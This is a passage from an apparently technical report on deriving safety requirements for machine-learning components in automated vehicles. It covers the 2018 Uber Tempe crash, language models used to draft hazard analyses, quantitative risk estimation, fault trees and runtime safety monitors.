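How long an error lasts can matter more than its size. A lane detector that is slightly wrong in one image may do no harm, but the same error over several seconds can steer a car out of its lane. Failure modes also combine. If a component assigns high confidence to a wrong output, other parts of the system may not correct it.

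*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) argued that ML has distinctive faults, such as flaws in the training set or learning algorithm, but no distinctive failure modes. Most software failures are incorrect outputs for a given input, so the standard's existing advice on failure analysis would apply. The table largely supports this, since a conventional program could produce any of the errors it lists. With ML, however, some errors will remain in the component, so the analysis also has to identify the conditions in which they are dangerous.

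### Harm without a fault

ISO 21448 covers harm from car systems that have not malfunctioned, a subject known as "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). Abbaspour and colleagues describe two sources of such harm: functional insufficiencies, meaning limits on what the system can do, and foreseeable misuse by drivers. A triggering condition is a circumstance that exposes an insufficiency and so leads to hazardous behaviour. For example, a detector trained mainly on images of people walking upright may have an insufficiency that nobody notices until a triggering condition occurs, such as a person crouching in the road.

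With ML, the boundary between a fault and an insufficiency is unclear. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* counts a gap in the training data as a fault, but a component with such a gap can be working exactly as its developers intended. A team that sorts problems strictly between the two standards could leave the gap out of both analyses.

Engineers can write specific requirements about a triggering condition. They can require the component to handle it, add another sensor that it does not affect, or exclude it from the operational design domain. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes an STPA-based method that links triggering conditions to measurable properties of ML perception components, such as their performance.

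The resulting requirements are not always checkable. In their study of hands-off driving, Abbaspour and colleagues traced unintended activation to a possible learning problem in the perception model. They then required the system to use "diverse sensing procedures" to ensure the car stays within its domain. A tester would still need to know which sensors count as diverse and how often the check may fail.

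### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at a point with no crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and had reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The software labelled her as follows.

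| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
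| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software misclassified the pedestrian, and its classification kept changing. It never recognised her as a pedestrian, but it kept tracking an object until the crash. It would have passed a test that checked only whether it had detected something in the road.

Several design rules made the classification error much more dangerous. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it kept losing the evidence that the woman was moving across the road. The software also treated any object labelled "other" as stationary, and generally expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane.

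The software was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict their path from their measured speed only if it had continuously classified them as pedestrians. This was a gap in the requirements, because Uber had good reason to expect the situation. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and the company trained operators for it.

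These rules used up time in which the car could have stopped. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a car travelling at 72 km/h (45 mph) needs about 42 metres to stop. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 46 metres away and the software predicted that she would continue along the next lane. A correct prediction then would have left just enough distance to stop, ignoring any delay in the computer or brakes.

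When the software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, another rule suppressed braking for one second. Uber had introduced this delay to reduce the risk of false alarms causing extreme manoeuvres, but it increased the risk of hitting someone. By the end of the delay, the car could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. The software sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

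Uber relied on the operator to take over in such an emergency, but the software gave no warning when the one-second delay began. The operator had been looking down towards a phone for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. It also called prolonged distraction a typical effect of supervising automation, which makes it a foreseeable misuse that ISO 21448 covers.

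Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo, which made the car, simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with ideal sensors. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

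Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite the crash as a notable example of a requirements failure, and the timeline supports this for the software's part. Better recall alone would not have removed the rules that discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions or delayed braking. A hazard analysis could have led to requirements to keep an object's position history when its label changes, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brake even when a collision is unavoidable.

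After the crash, Uber made all three changes and removed the one-second delay. In its simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. However, the software also recognised the woman as a pedestrian from 88 metres away, so the simulation does not show whether the new rules would have prevented the collision without better recognition.

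### Language models as aids to hazard analysis

Hazard analysis takes a lot of expert time, so researchers have tested whether language models can draft it. Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite two early studies in which about half of the output or less was correct. They gave a newer model, GPT-4o, the control diagram, losses and hazards for an example from the STPA handbook, and asked for up to 50 unsafe control actions or scenarios at a time. They report high accuracy, based on how many drafts a requirements engineer accepted as valid. The handbook is public, so the example may have been in the model's training data.

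Counting accepted drafts measures something like precision but not recall, because it leaves out the hazards the model missed. *From Law to Gherkin* (2025) found missing clauses, invented content and separate purposes merged into one in specifications that language models had written from food-safety regulations. Omissions are the most serious of these errors, according to the paper, because software can pass every test while violating a rule that nobody included. Reviewers can spot invented content more easily than omissions.

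Small differences in wording can also change a requirement. *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025) cites earlier work in which a model used "should" and "shall" inconsistently. In automotive safety, "shall" marks an obligation and "should" a recommendation.

Wu and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They gave nine models, including GPT-5.5, 1,000 cases from their collection of industrial HARAs and compared the answers with those of certified engineers. Another language model scored the written answers from 0 to 1, and its scores agreed closely with experts' ratings on a sample of 180. The models identified who was at risk well, averaging between 0.68 and 1.00, but none scored above 0.20 for matching the experts' account of how the hazardous event would unfold. In one example, the model left out the downhill slope and the 33-metre gap to the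 car ahead. The published summary of the scenario does not include a slope, so the model may not have had all the information the expert used.

The models were also poor at assigning ASILs. Wu and colleagues measured this with macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall and gives rare and common classes equal weight. The best result was 0.261, from GPT-5.5. A simple program with a few fixed rules scored 0.171, beating 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. The models were particularly weak at rating controllability. In one case, a person was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down. The experts rated the situation C1, which gave ASIL B, but the model's output was C3, which gave ASIL D. Raeisdanaei and colleagues had already doubted that language models could make this kind of judgement.

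That error was cautious, but many were not. The models wrongly assigned QM to 14.9% of the hazards that experts had graded ASIL A, B or C with ordinary prompts, and to 41.0% when prompted to write out their reasoning first. A team that accepted those answers would have dropped the ASIL requirements for real hazards. The highest accuracy in the study, 53.3%, came from a model prompted to reason first. Because QM is common in the data, a model can improve its accuracy by choosing QM more often, even as it downgrades more hazards. The results cover only one malfunction, and newer models may do better.

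In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a language-model tool that performs STPA. They identified further ways for such tools to fail, including citing standards that do not exist, writing constraints too vague to test, and leaving no record of which prompt produced which result. The 21 rules that their own tool follows in its analyses raised its average safety score by 79% in a set of adversarial tests. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no such difference.

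To guard against omissions, the tool also creates four blank entries for every control action, one for each way the action could be unsafe. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. But a language model also drafts the list of controllers and their actions, and the tool creates no entries for an action missing from that list.

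## Estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be

Hazard analysis identifies dangerous errors, but a requirement also needs an estimate of how often each error would injure someone. Engineers estimate this by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead from an ordinary situation to an injury.

### The rate of harm as a product

Suppose a component has to respond to a brief critical situation, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. The rate of harm at a given severity is then:

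> rate of critical situations × P(component fails) × P(nothing prevents the accident) × P(harm of that severity)

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. For example, the third factor is the chance that neither a person nor another safeguard prevents the accident once the component has failed.

The following numbers are only illustrative. A car has one critical encounter with a pedestrian per 1,000 hours, and the component misses the pedestrian with probability 10⁻⁴. Recovery then fails in 1 case in 10, and 3 in 10 collisions cause a severe injury.

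> 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 × 0.3 = 3 × 10⁻⁹ severe injuries per hour

The estimated rate is one severe injury in about 330 million hours. If the limit on misses were SMIRK's 7% instead of 10⁻⁴, the rate would be 700 times as high.

Engineers can also start from a tolerable rate of harm and solve for the failure probability. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW did this for a system that drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In one simplified example, a car meets a stopped vehicle partly blocking its lane about once in 50 hours. If the car never reacted, it would crash every time, and one crash in ten would be fatal, which gives 2 × 10⁻³ fatal crashes per hour. To meet a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the system may fail in at most one in two million of these encounters.

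Under ISO 26262, the same hazard is rated only ASIL B because the situation falls into a low exposure class. The calculation allows 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour (0.02 × 5 × 10⁻⁷), while the standard's ASIL B target for random hardware failures allows ten times as many. A team that knew only the rating would not realise how strict the requirement was.

Some tasks, such as following a truck, are continuous, so there are no separate encounters to count. For these tasks, Werling and colleagues replace the first two factors with the share of driving time spent in the situation and the failure rate per hour in that situation. If a car spends a fifth of its driving time behind trucks and brakes inadequately once per million hours behind them, the dangerous failure rate is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour of driving.

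The two-part probability used with ISO 14971 for medical devices is a shorter version of this product. In *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, van Vroonhoven writes it as P = P₁ × P₂ and notes that the split is optional. In the pedestrian example, P₁, the probability that the hazardous situation arises, would combine the first two factors (10⁻⁷ per hour), and P₂, the probability that it leads to harm, would combine the last two (0.03). The shorter version needs fewer estimates, but a low P₂ could reflect either good safeguards or mild injuries.

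Teams also need to agree on what P₁ covers. OpenRegulatory's *Risk Table FMEA*, a template for medical software, gives an example in which a wrong Covid prediction has a 1% probability of leaving an infected user believing they are healthy. That figure assumes the prediction is wrong, so a team would have to multiply it by the probability of a wrong prediction to get P₁ as van Vroonhoven defines it.

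### Where the numbers come from

No single source covers all four factors.

| Factor | Usual sources | Typical difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of critical situations | Traffic and incident data, recordings from customers' cars | The rate depends on exactly how the team defines the situation |
| Probability that the component fails | Recorded drives, test-track trials, simulation | Real encounters are rare |
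| Probability that nothing prevents the accident | Simulation, simple formulas, experience with driver assistance | People's reactions vary |
| Probability of a given severity | Accident statistics, crash simulations, injury-risk curves | Past crashes may differ from those of the new system |

Where data are lacking, estimates rely on expert judgement. For a tree falling in front of the car, Werling and colleagues assume that one such incident was reported on German motorways in ten years, and double the frequency to be cautious. After accounting for the number of lanes, traffic speed and the gap to the car ahead, they get 6 × 10⁻⁹ encounters per hour. Even if the system never reacts and every encounter ends in a crash, a 10% chance of severe injury gives only 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe injuries per hour, a risk they accept without writing a requirement.

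An injury-risk curve gives the probability of an injury at each crash speed. Researchers usually fit it to accident data by logistic regression, which produces an S-shaped curve:

> P(severe injury or worse) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × Δv))

Here Δv is the sudden change in a vehicle's speed, and a and b are the fitted numbers. The change depends on the masses of both vehicles. If they stay together after the impact, the car's Δv is the collision speed multiplied by the other vehicle's share of the total mass.

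For example, suppose a is −6 and b is 0.1 per km/h, both invented values. A car that hits a stationary car of equal mass at 60 km/h has a Δv of 30 km/h, which gives its occupant a 5% chance of severe injury. If it hits a stationary truck ten times its mass at the same speed, Δv is about 55 km/h and the chance is 37%.

The estimate also includes people in the other vehicle. If the risks of severe injury in the two vehicles are p and q, and the injuries are independent given the speed changes, the chance of at least one severe injury is p + q − pq. For the two equal cars, that is about 9%. The curves show the probability of an injury of a given severity "or worse" because the probability of only a light injury eventually falls as speed rises and more injuries become severe.

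### Why the same error can be harmless or fatal

Failing to detect a parked car is more dangerous when the vehicle is about to hit that car than when it is about to drive past it. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for distinguishing such cases while the vehicle is driving. The method requires a separate monitor that detects likely errors, for instance when the radar has detected an obstacle that the camera has missed.

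The method compares the scene as the vehicle perceived it with a corrected scene that includes the missing obstacle. For each scene, a prediction model generates 1,000 possible outcomes of the vehicle's current plan, and each outcome gets a danger score. The "relative scenario risk" is:

> P(B > θ, given that A ≤ θ)

A is the danger score in the perceived scene, B is the score in the corrected scene, and θ is a threshold that most outcomes in the perceived scene stay below. A high value means the plan looked safe only because of the error.

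The two scores are related, but the method samples them separately, so it uses a bound that holds for any relationship between them. Suppose 99% of outcomes in the perceived scene stay below the threshold, but only 5% of those in the corrected scene do. The relative risk is then at least 1 − 0.05/0.99, or about 0.95, before allowing for sampling error. The vehicle raises an alarm if the lower bound exceeds 0.9.

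Antonante and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated scenarios with perception failures, such as missed obstacles, imaginary obstacles and wrong speeds. A collision followed in only 24 of them. The best version of the method gave a warning in 22 of those 24 and raised five false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.86. A method based on the assumption that other road users would try to collide scored 0.39, because about three quarters of its alarms were false.

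The researchers designed the scenarios by hand, so the 76% does not measure how often perception errors are harmless on real roads. They also built the corrected scenes by adding small errors to the simulator's true data, whereas a real monitor might misidentify the failure or miss it.

The miss probability in the product formula should be the one for pedestrians on a collision course. A test set full of people on pavements could give a very different figure. A detector that responds late may still let the car slow down enough to avoid a collision or make it minor instead of fatal, so counting every late detection as a total failure would overestimate the risk. Werling and colleagues therefore model the distance at which each sensor detects an obstacle.

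### A model of road hazards at intersections

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) simulates how a car moves between safer and more dangerous situations. The model has eight states, defined by whether the car is at an intersection or between intersections, moving fast or slowly, and braking or not. Braking means the car has met a hazard, which it may detect on time, detect late or overlook. Accidents can happen only in the four braking states.

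An accident above 15 m/s (54 km/h) counts as serious and a slower one as minor. This replaces the gradual injury-risk curve with a single step. The threshold applies to collisions between four-wheeled vehicles and would be far too high for pedestrians.

The researchers estimated how often the car changes state from recordings of people driving on multi-lane roads at up to 80 km/h. They counted any deceleration of at least 2 m/s² as braking. For perception delays, they used figures from their earlier work, which correspond to an average of 0.8 seconds when driving fast between intersections and 2.9 seconds when driving slowly through them. They had no suitable data for some other inputs, such as how often a late detection ends in an accident, so they tried a range of values.

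The table shows the probability of an accident in 9,100 hours, or about a year of non-stop driving. The "driving policy" is the part of the system, including any safety monitor, that decides how to respond to a hazard.

| Assumed failures | Serious accident | Minor accident |
|---|---|---|
| Perception overlooks 1 hazard in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0012 |
| Driving policy fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵, with perfect perception | 0.012 | Just over 0.02 |
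| Perception overlooks 1 in 10,000, and the policy fails at 10⁻⁵ (twice that after late detection) | 0.018 | 0.03 |
| The same, but with policy failure rates ten times lower | 0.006 | 0.01 |

The driving policy had the greatest influence. Popov and colleagues say the accident probabilities in the second row are two orders of magnitude higher than in the first, but the table's figures for serious accidents differ by a factor of 12. In another set of runs, raising the share of overlooked hazards from one in a million to one in 100,000 made almost no difference.

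The location of perception errors also mattered. Errors during fast driving between intersections had the largest effect on serious accidents, followed by errors at speed within intersections. At low speed, errors within intersections had a larger effect than errors between them. A team could use such results to set stricter limits on missed detections in the situations where they are most harmful.

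The ranking of perception and driving policy is less certain. One input is a probability per hazard and the other is a rate over time, so the same number is not equally demanding for both. Overlooked hazards also cause surprisingly few accidents in the model. Even if the car had to brake for only one hazard an hour and overlooked 1 in 1,000, it would miss about nine in 9,100 hours, yet the chance of any accident was about 0.2%. Most of these "hazards" must therefore be situations that call for everyday braking. If a team counted only situations that usually end in a crash, it would have far fewer hazards, but each miss would be much more dangerous. All the factors in the product formula have to use the same definition of a hazard.

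### Limits for each class of consequence

The product formula treats the rate of critical situations as an input, but an automated car partly determines that rate. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) raises this objection to an earlier risk model, which took exposure from the traffic situation alone. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, give the example of a fault that limits a car's braking to 4 m/s². The fault is dangerous for a human driver who expects full braking. An automated car that has detected the fault can slow down and keep a longer distance, so that it rarely needs to brake harder.

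They propose setting limits on outcomes instead. A quantitative risk norm divides consequences into classes, from frightening someone to killing them, and sets a maximum frequency for each. Developers then sort every possible incident into types. For every consequence class j, the contributions must satisfy:

> Σₖ f(j, k) < F(j)

Here f(j, k) is how often incidents of type k cause consequences of class j, and F(j) is the limit for that class.

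One incident type in the paper is a collision with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user at less than 10 km/h. For illustration, Warg and colleagues assume that 70% of these collisions cause light injuries and 30% moderate ones. Suppose the norm allows 10⁻⁶ light and 4 × 10⁻⁷ moderate injuries per hour. If the team allows 10⁻⁶ such collisions per hour, the collisions would use up 7 × 10⁻⁷ of the first limit and 3 × 10⁻⁷ of the second, and all other incident types would have to share the rest. The safety goal is then to keep these collisions below 10⁻⁶ per hour, whatever causes them.

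A team can convert such a limit into a requirement for each encounter. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) sets its limits by impact speed, which correlates strongly with severity, and combines them with assumed rates at which a car meets pedestrians in cities and on highways. If the norm allowed one impact above a certain speed every 10⁸ hours and the car met a pedestrian in its path once every 1,000 hours, the permitted probability of such an impact would be 10⁻⁵ per encounter.

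The norm makes a complete list of safety goals possible, because developers can define incident types so that every collision belongs to exactly one of them, whereas nobody can list every traffic situation. Developers still have to show how often each type will occur, so they must analyse traffic situations at a later stage. In *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues propose checking whether the car meets the norm as it drives, given its current capability and surroundings.

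Warg and colleagues leave open what the limits should be. A common starting point is that the system should cause less harm than human drivers. *Risk Management Core* (2023) applies this to a fleet of 1,000 automated vans in Berlin, using a rough estimate of current crosswalk deaths per hour of driving. Werling and colleagues add a safety factor, requiring the system to outperform human drivers by a set margin at each level of injury.

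A system can meet an overall limit on harm even if the harm is distributed unfairly. Warg and colleagues note that few people would accept a low total of deaths if children were harder to detect and all the victims were therefore children. They also acknowledge that explicitly allowing a certain number of deaths per hour may seem controversial. Existing standards also tolerate some risk, but their grades make this less obvious.

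### Weak points in the estimates

Many teams read the risk from a matrix of frequency and severity classes, like the one in MIL-STD-882E, instead of multiplying probabilities. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found little research that rigorously tested whether these matrices improve decisions.

A risk matrix can rank hazards in the wrong order because it ignores differences within a class. Suppose one class covers hazards that occur up to ten times in a million hours, and the next covers more frequent ones. In that time, hazard A occurs nine times and injures nine people each time, 81 in total. Hazard B occurs 11 times and injures one person each time, 11 in total. If both fall into the same severity class, the matrix ranks B above A, although A injures more than seven times as many people. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox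 in which MIL-STD-882C, an earlier edition of the military standard, ranks two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order.

Risk matrices are not precise enough to set an error limit for a model, though it is reasonable to use them to keep workshops on track and present complex data, as the risk consultant Talbot (2018) argues. A matrix also rates hazards one at a time, and van Vroonhoven warns that several individually acceptable risks can add up to an unexpectedly large one.

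Raters can disagree as well. If one engineer rates a hazard S2, E3 and C2 and another rates it S3, E4 and C3, their ratings differ by only one step on each scale, but the first gives ASIL A and the second ASIL D. Written rules that link each class to measurable quantities such as speed can reduce this disagreement. Numerical estimates can also be badly wrong. If four factors are multiplied together and each is estimated at a third of its true value, the result is 81 times too low. However, engineers who use numbers can at least see which factor they disagree about.

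Rare events leave engineers with little data. If a sensor detects an obstacle in all of 1,000 trials, its observed failure rate is zero, but nobody should enter zero into the formula. Werling and colleagues use a Bayesian estimate, which starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely and then updates on the results:

> estimated failure probability = (failures + 1) / (trials + 2)

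If a component has no failures in 1,000 trials, its estimated failure probability is about 0.001. To reach the 10⁻⁴ in the pedestrian example, a team would need nearly 10,000 encounters without a miss, which would take about ten million hours of ordinary driving at one encounter per 1,000 hours. Developers therefore re-create rare situations on test tracks, using speeds and positions drawn from real traffic data. The accuracy of the resulting estimate depends on how closely the track tests match conditions on the road.

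The formula also assumes that trials are independent. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes a similar assumption in ISO 21448's example of false emergency braking, where events are assumed to be independent and their number proportional to the amount of driving. Errors that cluster in fog would break both assumptions.

Correlation between the factors can cause a larger error. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles, and it also lengthens the distance the car needs to stop because the road is slippery. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance list speed as a condition that affects detection, braking and the collision. The invented figures below have the same averages as the pedestrian example.

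| Weather | Share of encounters | Miss probability | Recovery fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5% |
| Rain | 10% | 8.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 55% |
| Average | | 10⁻⁴ | 10% |

Multiplying the averages gives 3 × 10⁻⁹ severe injuries per hour, as before. Calculating dry and wet encounters separately and adding the results gives 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, which is 4.6 times as high. The product formula is still correct if its third factor is the probability that recovery fails after a miss. That probability is 46% because most misses happen in rain, when recovery is more likely to fail, although recovery would fail in only 10% of all encounters.

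Engineers can account for dependence between factors by splitting a situation into sub-situations or by using deliberately cautious estimates. They can also build a Bayesian network, in which a condition such as rain can influence several factors at once. However, each added condition leaves less data for each combination, and the rare combinations with the least data may be the most dangerous.

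## Dividing a failure budget between the ML component and other safeguards

To set a failure budget, engineers start with a tolerable rate of harm for the whole system and divide it among the system's parts. The ML component's share depends on that rate and on what else would prevent an accident if the component were wrong.

### Choosing the tolerable rate

*State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) lists several criteria that developers of automated vehicles can borrow from other industries. One is to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which usually means reducing it until any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. Under ALARP, a team can't stop just because it has met a numerical limit. But ALARP doesn't supply a number to divide, and people can disagree about what is practicable. The stopping point is especially unclear with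 ML because a team can nearly always collect more training data. The National Academies committee describes an accuracy target in terms close to ALARP, as a trade-off between the cost of data, the component's error rate and the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the design.

Another criterion, GAMAB (from the French for "generally at least as good as"), compares a new system with the one it replaces, so the old system's service records can supply the target risk level. GAMAB is little help when nothing comparable exists, and it can preserve a level of risk that people no longer accept. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) argue in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* that matching today's road safety would not be enough, since road deaths have been falling.

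A German government ethics commission recommended in 2017 that regulators approve automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving, a criterion known as a positive risk balance. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, call the comparison of failure rates easy to grasp and measure. Turning that comparison into a failure budget takes several judgements. Gottschalk and colleagues start from Germany's rate of one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres. They assume that people will expect machines to be 10 to 100 times safer, and allot between a tenth and a half of the remaining risk to perception. This limits perception to causing between 4 × 10⁻¹² and 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal accidents per kilometre. These limits differ by a factor of 50, and the researchers call for public debate on the assumptions behind them.

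The choice of human baseline also affects how safe the system must be. Germany had 4.0 road deaths per billion kilometres in 2019, but only 1.1 on motorways. A motorway-only system that only had to match the average for all roads could be more than three times as dangerous as the human drivers around it. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) notes that EU Regulation 2022/1426 ties the human baseline to the operational design domain, while UN Regulation 157 does not. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) points out that automated vehicles also drive differently from people, so human accident data may not reflect the situations these vehicles get into.

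Both regulations define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. This definition allows for concerns that an average hides, such as harm that falls mostly on children. However, it gives no number, so developers need a further criterion for what is unreasonable, and it does not say who decides. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) criticises an industry white paper for giving developers an "outsized vote" by defining acceptable risk partly as risk that the developing company accepts.

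### Dividing the rate with a fault tree

Suppose a driverless car may fail to brake for at most 10⁻⁵ of the pedestrians on a collision course with it, the same per-encounter limit as in the earlier risk norm example. (All numbers in this example are invented.) The team can divide that limit using a fault tree, which connects smaller failures to the hazard through two kinds of gate. At an OR gate any one of the failures is enough, while at an AND gate all of them must happen.

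> OR gate: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ≈ p₁ + p₂ when both are small
>
> AND gate: P = p₁ × p₂ if the failures are independent

In a single-channel design, one ML component detects pedestrians and nothing checks it. Either a missed pedestrian or a brake failure causes the hazard, so an OR gate combines the two events and their probabilities add. If brake failures take up 2 × 10⁻⁶ of a 10⁻⁵ budget, the component may miss at most 8 pedestrians in a million. This design places the strictest possible requirement on the component, because its miss rate isn't multiplied by the failure probability of a second safeguard.

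Now suppose the team adds a radar that can trigger the brakes on its own and misses one pedestrian in 1,000. The system now misses a pedestrian only if both the radar and the ML component do, so an AND gate combines their failures, and the ML component may miss 8 in 1,000. This limit is 1,000 times looser than without the radar, provided that the failures are independent and the radar meets its own new requirement. If the ML component missed 7% of pedestrians, which is the limit in SMIRK's requirements, the radar could miss only about one in 9,000.

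The arithmetic allows more than one split. Pai describes how engineers allocate budgets from the top down, using the tree's logic and various rules of thumb, then calculate from the bottom up to check that the total is acceptable. The sign detector in Pai's example gets its budget from such a tree. Mobileye, which develops self-driving systems, starts from the human failure rate and sets separate targets for perception and driving policy. It counts only perception errors that inevitably lead to a crash, so its perception target doesn't cover every missed object.

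The gates also depend on which hazard the team is analysing. SMIRK brakes only if its radar and its camera component both indicate a pedestrian. A miss by either one is therefore enough to prevent braking, but ghost braking, where the car brakes on a clear road, happens only if both raise a false alarm. The table assumes that the radar and camera component err independently, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing a pedestrian and the same chance of a false alarm when the road is clear.

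| When the car brakes | Probability of a miss | Probability of ghost braking |
|---|---|---|
| The only channel reports a pedestrian | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| Either of two channels does | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Both of two channels do | 2 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| At least two of three channels do | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

With two channels, reducing one hazard slightly increases the other. A third channel reduces both but requires another sensor or model.

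### Monitors and fallbacks, and their own requirements

A safety monitor is a separate component that detects when the system is close to an unsafe state and triggers a response. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a collection of technical notes, describes this design as common in aircraft, railways and nuclear plants because it limits how much of the system needs a high level of trust. The probability of an accident becomes:

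> P(ML component fails) × (1 − coverage)

Coverage is the share of the component's dangerous failures that the monitor detects and handles safely. If the component misses one pedestrian in 1,000, the monitor would need 99.2% coverage to meet the budget of 8 × 10⁻⁶. Each safeguard that allows a looser requirement for the ML component needs its own requirements.

| Safeguard | Why the ML component may fail more often | What the safeguard needs |
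|---|---|---|
| Redundant channel | An accident requires both channels to fail | A maximum miss rate, especially for hazards the ML component misses |
| Runtime monitor | Some wrong outputs never reach the brakes or steering | Minimum coverage, a limit on false alarms and a maximum response time |
| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | The system doesn't rely on the component for inputs unlike its training data | A minimum detection rate for stated kinds of unfamiliar input |
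| Conventional fallback controller | The system can reach a safe state without the component | Sensors that still work after the failure, and a switch that acts in time |

Simple monitors are the easiest to specify. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an industrial robot that must not collide with people. Its monitor compares the braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, which a laser measures directly. A car needs more, because a laser reading alone cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and stopping for every object would make the car unusable. Its monitor therefore has to judge the ML component's inputs, internal activity or outputs, which is much harder.

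Monitors commonly look for inputs unlike the training data, as SMIRK's anomaly detector does. The National Academies committee wants every ML component to have such a detector. But an unfamiliar input isn't necessarily dangerous, and a familiar one can still produce an error, so Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging monitors by how well they detect wrong outputs. The detector's requirement is also hard to verify, because testers can use only unfamiliar inputs they already know about. The committee notes that nobody can check before deployment whether these are representative of what the system will encounter.

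*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) tested a monitor that rejects images in which a detector has probably missed a person. Its threshold was set so that it wrongly rejected 5% of safe images. On ordinary images, the detector's miss rate among accepted images fell from 35.7% to 15.5%. In bad weather, it fell only from 33.9% to 28.6%. Three methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, adapted to the same task, raised recall on ordinary images by at most about one percentage point. At ten images a second, a 5% false alarm rate would mean a false alarm about every two seconds, far too many for a monitor that triggers emergency braking.

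*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures that can capture the balance between safety and availability: the safety that the monitor adds, the hazard that remains, and the loss of availability. A team needs limits on at least the last two. Without a limit on lost availability, a monitor that never lets a car move would pass.

Detecting an error helps only if the system can respond safely. Some designs pair a learned controller with a simpler, rule-based one that takes over in dangerous situations. *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework* (2022) describes such a design and states that it depends on an accurate safety controller and accurate switching logic. These parts must then meet the strict requirements that the learned controller could not.

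Coverage can also change when developers retrain the ML component. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this in a driving simulator. A neural network drove the car, and a monitor could trigger emergency braking, using conventional software and data from lidar (a laser scanner). The researchers ran five versions of the network, from different stages of training, through 2,400 scenarios each. The table compares two of these versions in the lightest traffic.

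| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Monitor's coverage | 76% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |

The later version drove more safely on its own, but the car as a whole became slightly less safe because the monitor could not handle as large a share of the remaining mistakes. Averaged over all four traffic levels, the crash rate with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. A team that assumed the monitor would still handle the same share of mistakes would have predicted 0.107, 39% too low. The simulated car crashed every few kilometres, so the experiment shows that the effect can occur, but not how common it is in mature systems. Developers still need to reassess the component and monitor together after every retraining.

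### When two channels share a cause of failure

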